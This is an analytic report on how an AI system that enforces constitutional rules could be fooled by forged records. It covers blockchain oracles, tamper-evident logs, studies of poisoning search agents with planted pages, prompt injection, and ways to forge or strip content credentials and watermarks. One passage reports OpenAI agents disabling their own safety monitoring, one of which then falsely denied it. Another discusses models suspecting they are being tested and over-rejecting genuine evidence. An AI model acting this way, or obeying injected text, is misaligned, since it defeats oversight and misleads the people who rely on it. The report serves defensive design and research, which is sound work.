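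The two main accounts give different times for the edit. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the false advance just before 10:48 UTC (5:48 a.m. in Washington) on November 15. ISW puts it on the night of November 15 to 16, Eastern time. ISW's version is more plausible. An edit made before dawn on November 15 would have stayed on the map through a whole day of ISW's work, but ISW says it removed the edit before work began on November 16. A likely explanation is that 404 Media mislabeled 10:48 p.m. Washington time as UTC, which would place the edit in the night ISW names and about 70 minutes before the deadline, but this is only a guess.

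ISW had never agreed to settle bets, and told 404 Media that it strenuously objected. Its staff adjust the map throughout the day and may reverse any change until they finish. Polymarket had in effect treated an unfinished map as final. ISW now displays one note while its staff are editing and another when the day's map is final.

An enforcer could put other institutions in ISW's position by relying on their data. For example, a parliamentary library might run a convenient database of votes for students and journalists, and secure it only as well as that use requires. If an enforcer began to rely on the database, attackers would immediately have a reason to target it, and the librarians might not know why.

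### The oracle problem

Blockchain researchers call the difficulty that Polymarket ran into the oracle problem. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. A smart contract is a program stored on it that can hold money and pay it out automatically when some condition is met. All the computers must get the same result when they rerun the program, so it can't look up a map on the web, which might change between one computer's visit and the next. Instead, it relies on an oracle, a person or service that writes the outside fact into the ledger.

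The ledger then ensures that every computer has the same report from the oracle, that nobody can secretly alter it, and that the program pays out accordingly. It does not ensure that the report is true. A program that executes automatically is only as reliable as the data it is given, a limitation known as the oracle problem.

Taking the majority or median answer from many oracles protects against a few who lie or make mistakes, but not against a corrupted source that they all use. Twenty oracles following Polymarket's rule would have looked at the same red patch on the same map and given the same answer.

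An AI enforcer has an advantage over a smart contract because it can read a record's contents. A simple program that checked only the format and signature might have accepted the Moraes warrant, but a language model would probably flag a judge's order for his own arrest. An AI enforcer could also consider how likely an event seemed before the feed reported it. If informed people had put the odds at 300 to 1 against, an error in the feed is a serious possibility, and the enforcer should look for other evidence before acting. But a clever attacker would avoid absurd wording and could wait until an amendment seemed likely.

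### Waiting and objecting

In all three cases, someone discovered the main false entry within a day. An enforcer that waited 24 hours and then checked whether the entry was still there would not have acted on the Polish dispatches or the altered map. It probably would not have acted on the Moraes warrant either, because the council planned to have the corrected database running again within about a day.

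A 24-hour delay may not be enough in general. The Moraes warrant and the Polish mobilization were extremely conspicuous false entries, and hundreds of people had bet money on the map. Discreet changes last longer. Nigeria's altered tax laws had been public for about three months before Dasuki raised the matter in parliament, and the least conspicuous changes may still be undiscovered. The famous cases are therefore a poor guide to the right delay for an enforcer, which depends on how long it takes to find a false entry whose author wanted to hide it.

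Delay also does much more harm in some settings than in others. For a prisoner with a valid release order, one extra day is a day of unlawful detention. A term-limit amendment could usually wait for months, and a constitution could require that it pass well before an election. A long delay is therefore one of the least burdensome protections an enforcer could have, provided that it applies only to rules that rarely change in an emergency.

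An enforcer is also safer if it waits for a second person to approve a record before acting on it. ISW's edit would have failed if Polymarket had used the first map that ISW marked as final after the deadline, because a reviewer would have had to approve the change. Similarly, an enforcer could ignore an entry on a parliament's website until a second official has approved it from a separate account. That would stop a lone insider, but it might not have stopped the intruder in Brazil, who created a judge's account and could perhaps have created another to approve the first one's work.

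Waiting helps only if somebody can use the time to object. Polymarket normally settles its bets through UMA, a system designed to allow for objections. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and anyone who disagrees has about two hours to put down their own. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on the answer. This works well when the truth is easy to look up. On the night of the Myrnohrad edit, an objector could have cited the clause about errors but would have had trouble proving that the map contained an error, because its owner had not yet corrected it. A two-hour window that opened that night would have closed before ISW's staff came to work.

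A dispute procedure also leads attackers to target whoever decides the dispute. In March 2025, a Polymarket bet of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States that month settled as "yes" although there was no agreement. One large holder of UMA tokens had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes on the outcome. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its own guidance but gave no refunds.

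In Poland, a formal dispute procedure would have added little, because the agency and the government objected within minutes without one. In Brazil, it could have helped more. If the database had notified judges of every order issued in their names and let them block an order for a few hours, the judges named on the ten release orders could have disowned them. This would work only if the notices went to contact details that the intruder couldn't change. The intruder's accounts in 2023 used private email addresses, which helped get past the login checks. CNJ's *Portaria Presidência Nº 158 de 13 de abril de 2026* (2026) banned text messages and other private channels for recovering judicial passwords.

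### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An append-only log is a list to which people can add entries but from which they can't remove or change any without detection. In the simplest design, each new entry comes with a hash computed from the entry itself and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the hash after *n* entries. If someone changes entry 5, *h*₅ changes, which changes *h*₆ and every hash after it. Anyone who saved yesterday's hash can recompute it from the log and see that the two don't match. Large logs arrange the hashes in a tree instead of a chain, which makes checking faster. Proving that an entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

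Web browsers already rely on public, append-only logs to help expose false certificates. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, and someone used one of them to spy on the connections of about 300,000 Google users, mostly in Iran. The certificates passed the ordinary checks because a real authority had signed them. Google's engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of such logs. Chrome and several other browsers now reject certificates that lack proof of submission to these logs. A certificate authority can still issue a false certificate for Google, but Google can find it by checking the logs if it was submitted to them, as these browsers require.

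A public log of the Brazilian database would have worked in much the same way. Judges could have watched it for orders in their own names, and the council's technicians could have used it to list everything the suspicious account had done, without restoring a backup. It would not have kept the false entries out, since the intruder had a judge's privileges and could have added to the log. It would have been most useful against deletion. A user would have had to add a cancellation to cancel a warrant, so a gang member's warrant could no longer have vanished without a trace. Some warrants must stay secret until the police have made the arrest, so the public version would have to contain hashes of them instead of the text.

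A log of the ISW map would have kept a record of the red patch after its removal, including the account that drew it and the exact time, so there would be no doubt about what 10:48 meant. The log might also have deterred an insider who expected the edit to disappear by morning. A log would have made the least difference in Poland, where the agency withdrew the reports openly and journalists had already copied them.

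### When the operator is the attacker

All of these protections work better when the institution that runs the feed is honest. The state owns PAP, and Tusk's government had taken control of it from the previous government's appointees only months earlier. If the false report had suited the government, PAP might not have withdrawn it and the government might not have denied it.

A government that controls the police could use a waiting period to arrest likely objectors, and a dispute procedure is worthless if the president chooses who decides the disputes. An enforcer could pause the waiting period if objectors are arrested or newspapers are closed, but it would still need a source of information about those events.

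An append-only log doesn't prevent its operator from adding a false entry, and it would preserve a vote of 214 that never took place just as it would a real one. The operator can also leave out something that did happen, such as a court's ruling against the amendment, or keep two logs and show one to the enforcer and the other to the public. Each log is consistent by itself, so neither reader notices anything wrong. To guard against a second log, independent witnesses, such as foreign universities, can sign the log's latest hash at regular intervals, so that the enforcer can refuse any version they haven't signed. This ensures that everyone sees the same entries, though some of those entries may still be false.

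Logs make it much harder to invent past events. Suppose a constitution required a 300-member parliament to log an amendment's text when a member introduced it, then each committee report, and finally every member's vote by name. A president who decided in May to fake an amendment could not claim that the process had begun in January. The government would have to stage the whole procedure in public over several months, and the members would see votes they had never cast recorded under their names.

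Members could also sign their votes with their own private keys. The gazette office could not then invent a majority, and a president who needed 200 votes would have to persuade or threaten 200 members, or steal their keys. But someone has to certify which keys belong to members, and a government that controls the certificate authority could certify 200 new keys of its own, much as the intruder in Brazil created a judge. To prevent that, members could enter their keys in the log on the day they took their seats, with the witnesses watching. The enforcer would also have to be suspicious of replacement keys, especially if many appeared just before a vote on a third term for the president, because more than a few members are unlikely to lose their keys at the same time.

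## How AI models judge fabricated and genuine evidence

Even when signatures and logs protect the records well, an enforcer's AI model still has to read them and decide what happened. Specialized deepfake detectors could score videos for it, but the model would have to weigh those scores against everything else. The best evidence on how well models weigh evidence comes from tests of search agents, language models that search the web before they answer. Researchers plant false pages among the real ones and count how often the agent accepts their claims.

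Nobody seems to have run such a test with constitutional amendments. Many of the fakes promote products, because companies already try to influence what chatbots recommend. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a television investigation from March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices.

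### Tests with planted pages

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models searched as usual, but the researchers replaced up to three of the ten search results with fakes promoting a particular product or service. An attack counted as successful if the model's final answer recommended that product or service. Across six kinds of attack, the success rate averaged 13.4%, ranging from 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash.

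Bi and colleagues tested ten agents, several of them newer, with invented brands. Each agent could search and read for up to ten rounds. The researchers presented the same false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion, inside an ordinary-looking guide or review, and with fake ratings, certificates and test reports. They ran each agent with standard instructions and again with a warning about manipulated pages. The table shows how often three of the agents endorsed a fake brand after coming across it.

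| Model | Bare claim | Fake supporting evidence | Bare claim, with warning | Fake supporting evidence, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |

One Claude model resisted every attack in the first study, while another endorsed about half of the best-supported fakes in the second. The studies used different tests as well as different models. Bi and colleagues counted even weak praise such as "worth considering" as an endorsement, and they left out cases in which the agent never saw the fake. A score of 0% in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a different kind of forgery.

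*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested models on invented people and events, so that a model could not already know the answers. The researchers generated four small internets with 15,476 articles in all, then put a single false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could still find the true articles. It barely increased its searches and page visits (from 6.45 to 6.61 per question) and remained confident in its wrong answers. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, which shows that the questions were answerable. GPT-5 is an old model by now, and its successors would probably do better.

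An enforcer would have an easier task than these agents in one respect, because its designers could limit it to a few official sources. But a president seeking a third term could probably publish false records on real government websites, which Chen and colleagues assumed attackers could not do.

### Trusting a page because it looks official

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person or thing. When the two tables were attributed to different kinds of sources, the models tended to believe a government agency over a newspaper, and a newspaper over a private person or a social media account. This is a reasonable default, but the agencies were invented too, so the models were responding only to names such as "Civil Registry", which anyone can put on a document.

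In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a single fake page with an institutional name and made-up credentials succeeded 14.2% of the time on average. The success rate also depended on the software around the model. OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI assistants, raised the rate for Gemini 3 Flash by 31.8 percentage points but made two other models harder to fool. An enforcer's builders would therefore need to test the complete system and retest it whenever they changed a part.

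An ordinary program can check the gazette's signature and label each document before the model reads it. The model then doesn't have to judge whether a page is official, and a convincing letterhead makes no difference.

Even a true, official document can mislead a model. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave search agents factual documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by as much as 17.3. An attacker could similarly send an enforcer a real, correctly signed record of 214 votes for an amendment about judges when the question was whether parliament had changed the term limit. The enforcer should therefore have to match the bill number and exact text before it considers the vote count.

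### Counting repetition as confirmation

Schuster and colleagues also showed the models one table from a government agency and two identical copies of a conflicting table, both from the same social media account. The second copy added no evidence, but it made all 13 models favor the account over the agency. When the researchers showed the conflicting table once and attributed it to two accounts, the models kept their preference for the agency. The models therefore responded more to repeated text than to agreement between sources, even though a second source is better evidence than a second copy. Telling them to ignore repetition helped somewhat. Retraining one small model and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79.2%.

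Chen and colleagues got a different result with Gemini 3 Flash. Extra copies of one fake page did not make it more persuasive, but adding different fake pages did. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one fake source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Exact copies may have had so little effect because Gemini 3 Flash is newer than the models in the other study and also had real search results to read. Resistance to exact copies offers little protection, though, since a forger with a language model can write three different pages almost as easily as one. The model judging the pages would need to find out whether they had a common origin.

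Warning agents about manipulation made them check more often, but checking did not always help. In the study by Bi and colleagues, the warning raised the share of cases in which an agent found independent evidence about the fake brand from about 2% to 17%. That share was almost the same for all three kinds of fake. Yet the warned agents still endorsed 28.6% of the fakes that made a bare claim and 38.6% of those with fake supporting evidence. An enforcer should therefore have a fixed rule for what happens when a check fails. For example, if parliament's own record does not contain the vote, the enforcer should be unable to accept the amendment, however persuasive the other documents are.

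Agents can also mislead each other. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, put agents in groups where they could exchange messages, keep private memories and search a shared, simulated web. Some agents were instructed to promote a false claim. When another agent came to accept the claim, it published a supporting article, which the rest could find and treat as further evidence. Up to 96.0% of the agents without such instructions accepted the claims. When the promoters stopped, acceptance hardly fell, because the articles and memories remained. The best remedy cut acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%.

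Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose starting many copies of an AI judge and letting them compare conclusions. The copies should commit to their judgments before they see any others, since otherwise one mistaken copy may persuade the rest. If an institution withdraws a false record, as the Polish Press Agency did, the enforcer should also discard every summary and memory based on it. Starting a fresh copy would do this well, as long as the documents it reads no longer include the false record or any articles that repeat it.

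### Documents that give orders

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it has to read as one stream of text. An attacker can exploit this by adding a passage addressed to the model, perhaps telling it that the document has already passed every check. This is called prompt injection. A human clerk who found such a passage in a law gazette would distrust the whole document, but a model may do what the passage says.

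When Chen and colleagues hid instructions in web pages, the attack never succeeded against 11 of the 13 models and succeeded 2.3% of the time against each of the other two. When they hid false facts in the same places instead, the success rate against Gemini 3 Flash, one of those two, rose from 2.3% to 18.2%. The model had apparently learned to ignore instructions in web pages but not to question the pages' factual claims.

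These low rates come from prepared texts, and an attacker who practiced on a copy of the model might do better. Limiting what the document-reading model can do would be safer. It could be allowed only to fill in a form with the bill number, date and vote count, and a separate program that never sees the document could check the form against the constitution's requirements and parliament's log. A hidden instruction might still make the model enter 214 votes instead of 190, but it could not make the program skip the check against the log.

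A model can also exceed its authority without any attacker. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent in completing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

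An enforcer could make a similar mistake if a clerk asked it to update its register of laws and it took the request as authority to remove the term limit. The message would be authentic, and the clerk might be entitled to send it, but nobody with the power to change the limit would have meant to change it. The enforcer's designers could prevent this by listing the few acts that can change a constitutional rule and letting no other message change one, however it is worded.

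### The morning of Maduro's capture

The opposite failure became public on January 3, 2026, when the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Just before 9 a.m. in New York, Wired magazine asked the free versions of several chatbots why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply: "That didn't happen." ChatGPT added that Maduro was still in power and suggested that sensational headlines or social media misinformation had caused the confusion. Perplexity, a search service that advertises accurate real-time answers, also denied the capture.

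Claude and Gemini did better than ChatGPT when asked about the US capture of Nicolás Maduro, as the AI researcher Gary Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude also began by saying the event had not happened as far as it knew, but added that its knowledge ended in January 2025. Claude then searched the web and summarized the morning's events from ten news sources. Gemini cited 15 sources.

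All language models have a training cutoff, a date after which they have learned nothing new. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, so Wired called the wrong answers expected behavior. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). They asked ChatGPT the same question two days later and got the right answer, because this time it searched the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. Searching takes time and money, so chatbots use automatic rules to decide which questions need it, and on January 3 those rules apparently failed to trigger a search.

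Another reason for Perplexity's answer, according to a company spokesman, was that the system had flagged Wired's question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it. An enforcer would probably have a similar filter, because most reports of sudden constitutional change would be fake. The enforcer should check suspicious reports more thoroughly, but Perplexity's filter had the opposite effect.

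The enforcer's designers could easily require it to consult current records every time, but deciding how much its prior expectations should count is harder. If a model gives an event a probability of 1 in 1,000 and then receives evidence that is 100 times as likely if the event happened as if it did not, the probability rises to only about 9%. Such caution would have protected an enforcer from the false advance on the map of Myrnohrad, but could also have led it to reject evidence of Maduro's capture. The error can be large if the model's expectations are out of date, because an amendment that seemed very unlikely at the training cutoff may have become likely after an election.

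An answer of "I don't know" from ChatGPT would have been harmless. Similarly, an enforcer should be able to report that it has not yet confirmed an amendment without declaring that parliament never passed it. The amendment's supporters would then know to send better evidence.

### Mistaking real events for tests

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's new model Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he showed it news articles and images while its search tool was off. The model responded that he had made them with AI and pointed to supposed "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries. It changed its answer after searching the web.

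This is worrying because the model gave specific reasons for thinking that real documents were fake. A person reviewing an enforcer's decision might find such reasons convincing, particularly if they concerned technical details of an image. The reviewer could check them by asking the model to analyze documents known to be genuine in the same way. If it found signs of forgery in those too, its reasons would be weak evidence that the disputed documents were fake.

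Other users had similar experiences. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking the model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario". A commenter on *Gemini’s Hypothetical Present* reported often seeing the same kind of reasoning.

AI companies test their models with many invented situations, so a model may learn to treat an unusual situation as a test. Newer models seem more prone to this. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. If an AI system had to decide whether a disputed vote on a third presidential term counted, the situation would look very much like one a safety researcher had made up. A system that took it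 for a test might dismiss a genuine amendment, or do whatever it thought the testers wanted.

The same suspicion makes an enforcer harder to test. If every drill used a forged amendment, a model could get a perfect score by rejecting anything that looked like a drill. Testers should therefore use genuine amendments in about half of the drills and present them the same way as the forged ones, so that a model can't work out the right answer just by recognizing a drill.

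Chen and colleagues found a case where the model that resisted fabricated evidence also rejected genuine evidence. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw in ten situations. When all the search results were genuine, Claude wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight situations and GPT in none. When three pages promoted an invented add-on, GPT recommended installing it in all ten situations and Claude in none.

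The sample is small, and Claude made no such mistakes in 11 trials with other software. But its false rejections of OpenClaw disappeared when the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the add-on only read information and did not act on it. Claude seems to have been more suspicious when more was at stake. That is often sensible, but a change to a presidential term limit always has high stakes, so an enforcer with this tendency might reject genuine amendments far more often than genuine minor laws.

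### Reading a scanned roll call

Some parliaments publish votes as scanned pages, so an enforcer would have to find each member's name and the mark beside it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

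Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so models probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary documents. But a roll call requires a long series of correct readings. If a model reads each of 300 entries correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about a 74% chance of reading the whole list without a mistake. One mistake would have mattered in Zimbabwe's Senate, where the amendment received 53 votes and needed 54, but not in a vote where 214 members supported an amendment that needed 200.

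Asking a second model may not catch the error. Every model tested in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual skills, failed on more than half of the counting questions, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It would be better for parliament to publish each vote as signed text, which an ordinary program can count without error. For older records that exist only on paper, the enforcer should compare its count with the announced total and ask a person to look at the page if the two differ.

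### What models do well

Models can check documents much faster than people and repeat the checks as often as needed. Dasuki took three days to check Nigeria's tax acts against parliament's records. A model could compare every new gazette with every earlier version of each bill on the day the gazette appeared, and again whenever a new document arrived. It could find small changes in thousands of obscure laws that no member of parliament would have time to read.

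An enforcer could also use far more computation on each decision than a chatbot can. In the study by Bi and colleagues, the warning about manipulated pages increased the amount of text the models processed by an average of 24.5%, which would be a trivial increase when verifying a constitutional amendment. Letting a model reason at length before answering also helped. Combined with the warning, it cut the rate at which the small model Qwen3.8-27B endorsed fakes from 43.3% to 23.5%. In Shah and Ozgur's test, the models could have checked many more sources but rarely did. An enforcer's designers can require such checks.

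Models are also improving. With the warning, Qwen3.8-27B endorsed between 23% and 25% of the fakes, depending on how the researchers presented them. Qwen3.5-397B, an older model almost 15 times as large, endorsed between 27% and 48%. Future models may well judge documents better than most officials. But forgers can use better models too, and Bi and colleagues already wrote their fake pages with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

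For now, models seem better suited to finding contradictions than to deciding alone that an amendment is genuine. If a model wrongly reports that two versions of a law differ, a clerk can compare them and correct the error in a few minutes. But if a model wrongly accepts an amendment, a president may get another term before anyone notices.

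## Content credentials and watermarks

A model can more easily tell whether a video shows a real vote if the parliament that filmed the vote has signed the file. Content credentials, the best-known system for signing media, come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Sony. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes the system as opt-in. Camera makers use the system to sign photographs, and AI companies use it to label what their models produce.

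An enforcer could therefore use credentials to confirm that a recording came from parliament, or to detect that an AI model generated it. Credentials are much better suited to the first task, because parliament wants its recordings to carry them and a forger does not want a fake to be labelled.

### One recording, step by step

Suppose a camera in the chamber records the invented country's 300-member assembly voting on the term-limit amendment. The camera stores a private key and a certificate in the name of parliament's recording office.

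When the recording ends, the camera's software computes a hash of the video and builds a manifest, a block of data stored in the video file. The manifest contains the hash and a list of statements, which C2PA calls assertions. These might give the date and the camera model, and state that a camera captured the footage. The software signs all this with the private key. Because the signature covers the hash, if someone moves the signed statements to a different video, the hash won't match that video.

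The software then contacts a timestamp authority, an independent service that signs a note of the current time and attaches it to the signature. Certificates expire, often within a year or two. The timestamp is meant to show anyone who checks the video in ten years that the office signed it while its certificate was still valid.

Next, an editor cuts the three-hour session down to the ten minutes around the vote. The shorter file has a different hash. If the editing software supports C2PA, it adds a second manifest that records the cut, refers back to the first manifest, and contains the new hash and a new signature. If it doesn't, the credentials either disappear or no longer match the file.

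Finally, the enforcer runs a validator, a program that checks credentials. According to the Microsoft report by Young and colleagues, the validator's main steps are to look for a signed manifest, check the signature, confirm that the signer's certificate is on a trust list, and compare the hash in the manifest with one it computes from the file.

C2PA publishes a trust list for products that have passed its certification program, but an enforcer should keep a much shorter list of its own. Anybody who buys a certified camera can make a validly signed video, and only parliament's own certificate connects a video to parliament.

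Validators that use different lists of trusted root certificates can disagree about the same file. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) examined 187 clips from Seedance, an AI video generator sold by BytePlus. The certificate behind the clips' signatures led back to a root that Mozilla trusts for email but that was not on C2PA's list. A validator that accepted every well-known root would have treated the signer as trusted.

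### What a valid result proves

When every check succeeds, the results show the enforcer that whoever controls a particular key made particular statements about exactly this file, but not that the statements are true. According to Young and colleagues, how far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer.

A valid manifest also doesn't establish what a scene means. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan et al., 2026) points out that a valid manifest can support a chain of custody without establishing that the event took place, and that a signed history may leave out the event in dispute. Parliament's recording office could sign a genuine ten-minute clip of 214 members voting in favor and leave out the moment, an hour later, when the speaker annulled the vote. If a government staged a whole session with actors, the manifest might not contain a single false statement,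 because a camera in the chamber really did film those people on that date.

Missing credentials prove even less. C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against complete removal of a manifest, and removal often happens by accident. *Visual Attribution Limits* tested FFmpeg, a free program that many websites and editing tools use to process video. Every kind of repackaging or re-encoding tested removed the manifests from the clips of all four vendors that used C2PA. A genuine clip of the vote that has passed through a few websites will therefore often look like a clip that never had credentials.

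The enforcer could still require signed recordings if it fetched them directly from parliament's archive and parliament signed every session. But if a camera's certificate expired before the vote, the enforcer would then reject a genuine recording.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Because credentials fall off so easily, companies combine them with two methods that depend on the picture or sound itself.

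A watermark is a signal that software hides in a file by making changes too small to notice. A matching decoder can read it. AI companies mostly use watermarks to label their output as AI-made, as Google does with its SynthID system. Parliament could use the same technique to mark genuine recordings, hiding in each one a number that identifies the original in its archive.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) used Pixel Seal, a watermark developed by Meta that hides a 256-bit pattern in an image. The decoder extracts 256 bits from any image it receives and counts how many match the pattern. In an unmarked image, about half match by chance. Nemecek and colleagues counted a watermark as present if more than 75% matched. If the bits from an unmarked image behave like coin tosses, 75% is eight standard deviations above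 the average, and the chance of reaching it is less than one in a trillion. False alarms should therefore be extremely rare unless somebody adds a watermark on purpose.

A fingerprint requires no change to the file. Fingerprinting software computes a "soft" hash from a simplified version of the picture, so similar files get the same or similar hashes, unlike with ordinary hashing. An enforcer that received a blurry clip from social media could search a database of parliament's recordings for its fingerprint to find the session it came from. Unrelated files sometimes match too, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches.

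Because the picture's fingerprint tolerates small changes, it might stay almost the same if a forger altered only the speaker's announcement, from 190 votes to 214. The enforcer should use the fingerprint only to find the original, and take the number from the original.

Jia and colleagues define the durability of a signal as the probability that a verifier can still read it after the processing that a file typically undergoes, given that it was readable before:

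*D* = P(readable afterwards | readable before)

Content credentials had a durability of 0 in the FFmpeg tests. Nemecek and colleagues made 1,500 degraded copies of images watermarked with Pixel Seal by compressing them, cropping them or imitating a screenshot. Even the worst copy matched 90% of the watermark's pattern, so Pixel Seal's durability in that test was 1.

Neither figure is fixed, and the second holds only if nobody tries to remove the watermark. Watermarks survive accidental damage far better than deliberate removal. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks, and Young and colleagues cite methods that remove them almost every time with little loss of quality.

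### AI images with valid credentials

Software checks credentials and watermarks separately, so a file can pass one check and contradict the other. To produce such files, Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, and replaced its built-in watermark with Pixel Seal. They then signed the same images with two different manifests. One listed an AI model as the image's creator, and the other described the image only as edited in a photo program. Both had valid signatures, and the researchers had not stolen a key or broken any cryptography.

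The researchers uploaded one of the images to Content Credentials Verify, a public website for checking credentials. The site displayed the image as AI-generated when it had the honest manifest and as human-edited when it had the misleading one. Both times it also showed a warning that the certificate's issuer was unrecognized, because the researchers had made their own certificate. A certificate from a recognized company would have removed that warning.

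Their remedy was a joint check that reads both the manifest and the watermark and compares the results. They tested it on 3,500 images, in seven sets of 500.

| Watermark | Credentials | Images | Conclusion of the joint check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 500 | No evidence either way |
| Present | None | 500 | AI-made |
| Present | Valid, AI origin disclosed | 500 | AI-made and honestly labeled |
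| Present | Valid, AI origin omitted | 2,000 | AI-made with misleading credentials |

The last row includes the 1,500 degraded copies. The joint check put every image in the right category.

That is a good argument for performing both checks, but a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The researchers had added the watermark themselves, knew which pattern to look for and did not try to remove it. All 3,500 files came from the same 500 AI images, so the test included no genuine photograph with genuine credentials, which an enforcer would most need to recognize. It also covered only still images and one kind of watermark. Nemecek and colleagues note that if the watermark had been too weak to survive, only the misleading manifest would have been left as evidence, and the joint check would have missed the deception.

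A forger can also use a model that adds no watermark. According to a survey that Nemecek and colleagues cite, only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. Suppose forgers chose among those generators at random and left any watermark in place. Then 62% of forgeries would have no watermark, and finding none would multiply the odds that an image was genuine by only 1 / 0.62, or about 1.6. Serious forgers would not choose at random, so the real figure is probably closer to 1. An enforcer should therefore infer almost nothing from the lack of a watermark. It can treat an AI watermark as strong evidence that a model made or altered the recording, although somebody could add one to genuine footage.

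Nemecek and colleagues say that C2PA's specification lets signers omit that a file was made by AI. C2PA's implementation guidance is stricter than this suggests. Every standard manifest must record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one, and newly created content needs a source type, such as AI-generated. The misleading manifest recorded only an edit, so it may not have met these requirements, but the public checking site displayed it anyway. Enforcing the requirements would catch signers who leave out the required information, but not those who falsify it.

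### Pointing a camera at a screen

A forger could also play a fake session on a large, sharp screen and film it with a certified camera. The camera would correctly record that it captured the footage, and when. This record would not need an AI label, because no AI was used in the capture itself.

According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, supported cameras can record information that distinguishes a real three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, Sony's verification service works only for still images. Sony cautions that the service verifies how a photo was made, not whether claims about what it shows are true.

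Even a perfect version would be awkward to use in a parliament. Many chambers display vote results on an electronic board, so the most informative genuine photograph of a vote might well be one of a screen.

If the enforcer accepts only recordings signed with parliament's certificate, an outsider can't fool it by filming a screen at home. But when the government itself is the suspected forger, parliament's camera is the one the enforcer has most reason to doubt. It would then need recordings from opposition members and journalists in the gallery, who use ordinary phones and cameras, and a forger could plausibly fake those recordings by filming a screen.

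### The Nikon camera

These limits would remain if every camera and validator worked as intended. In practice, some have not.

In August 2025 Nikon added content credentials to its Z6 III camera through a service aimed mainly at media organizations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could make it sign a picture taken by a different, uncertified camera. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airplane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed image was an exact digital copy, not a photo of a screen.

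Nikon confirmed the flaw on September 4, suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Horshack thought the company had done everything it could. The suspension stopped cameras from getting new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's online service.

Revoking those cameras' certificates should have solved the problem, but the available validators did not check for revocation unless the user told them to. Horshack's fakes failed when he forced the check but still passed under the default settings.

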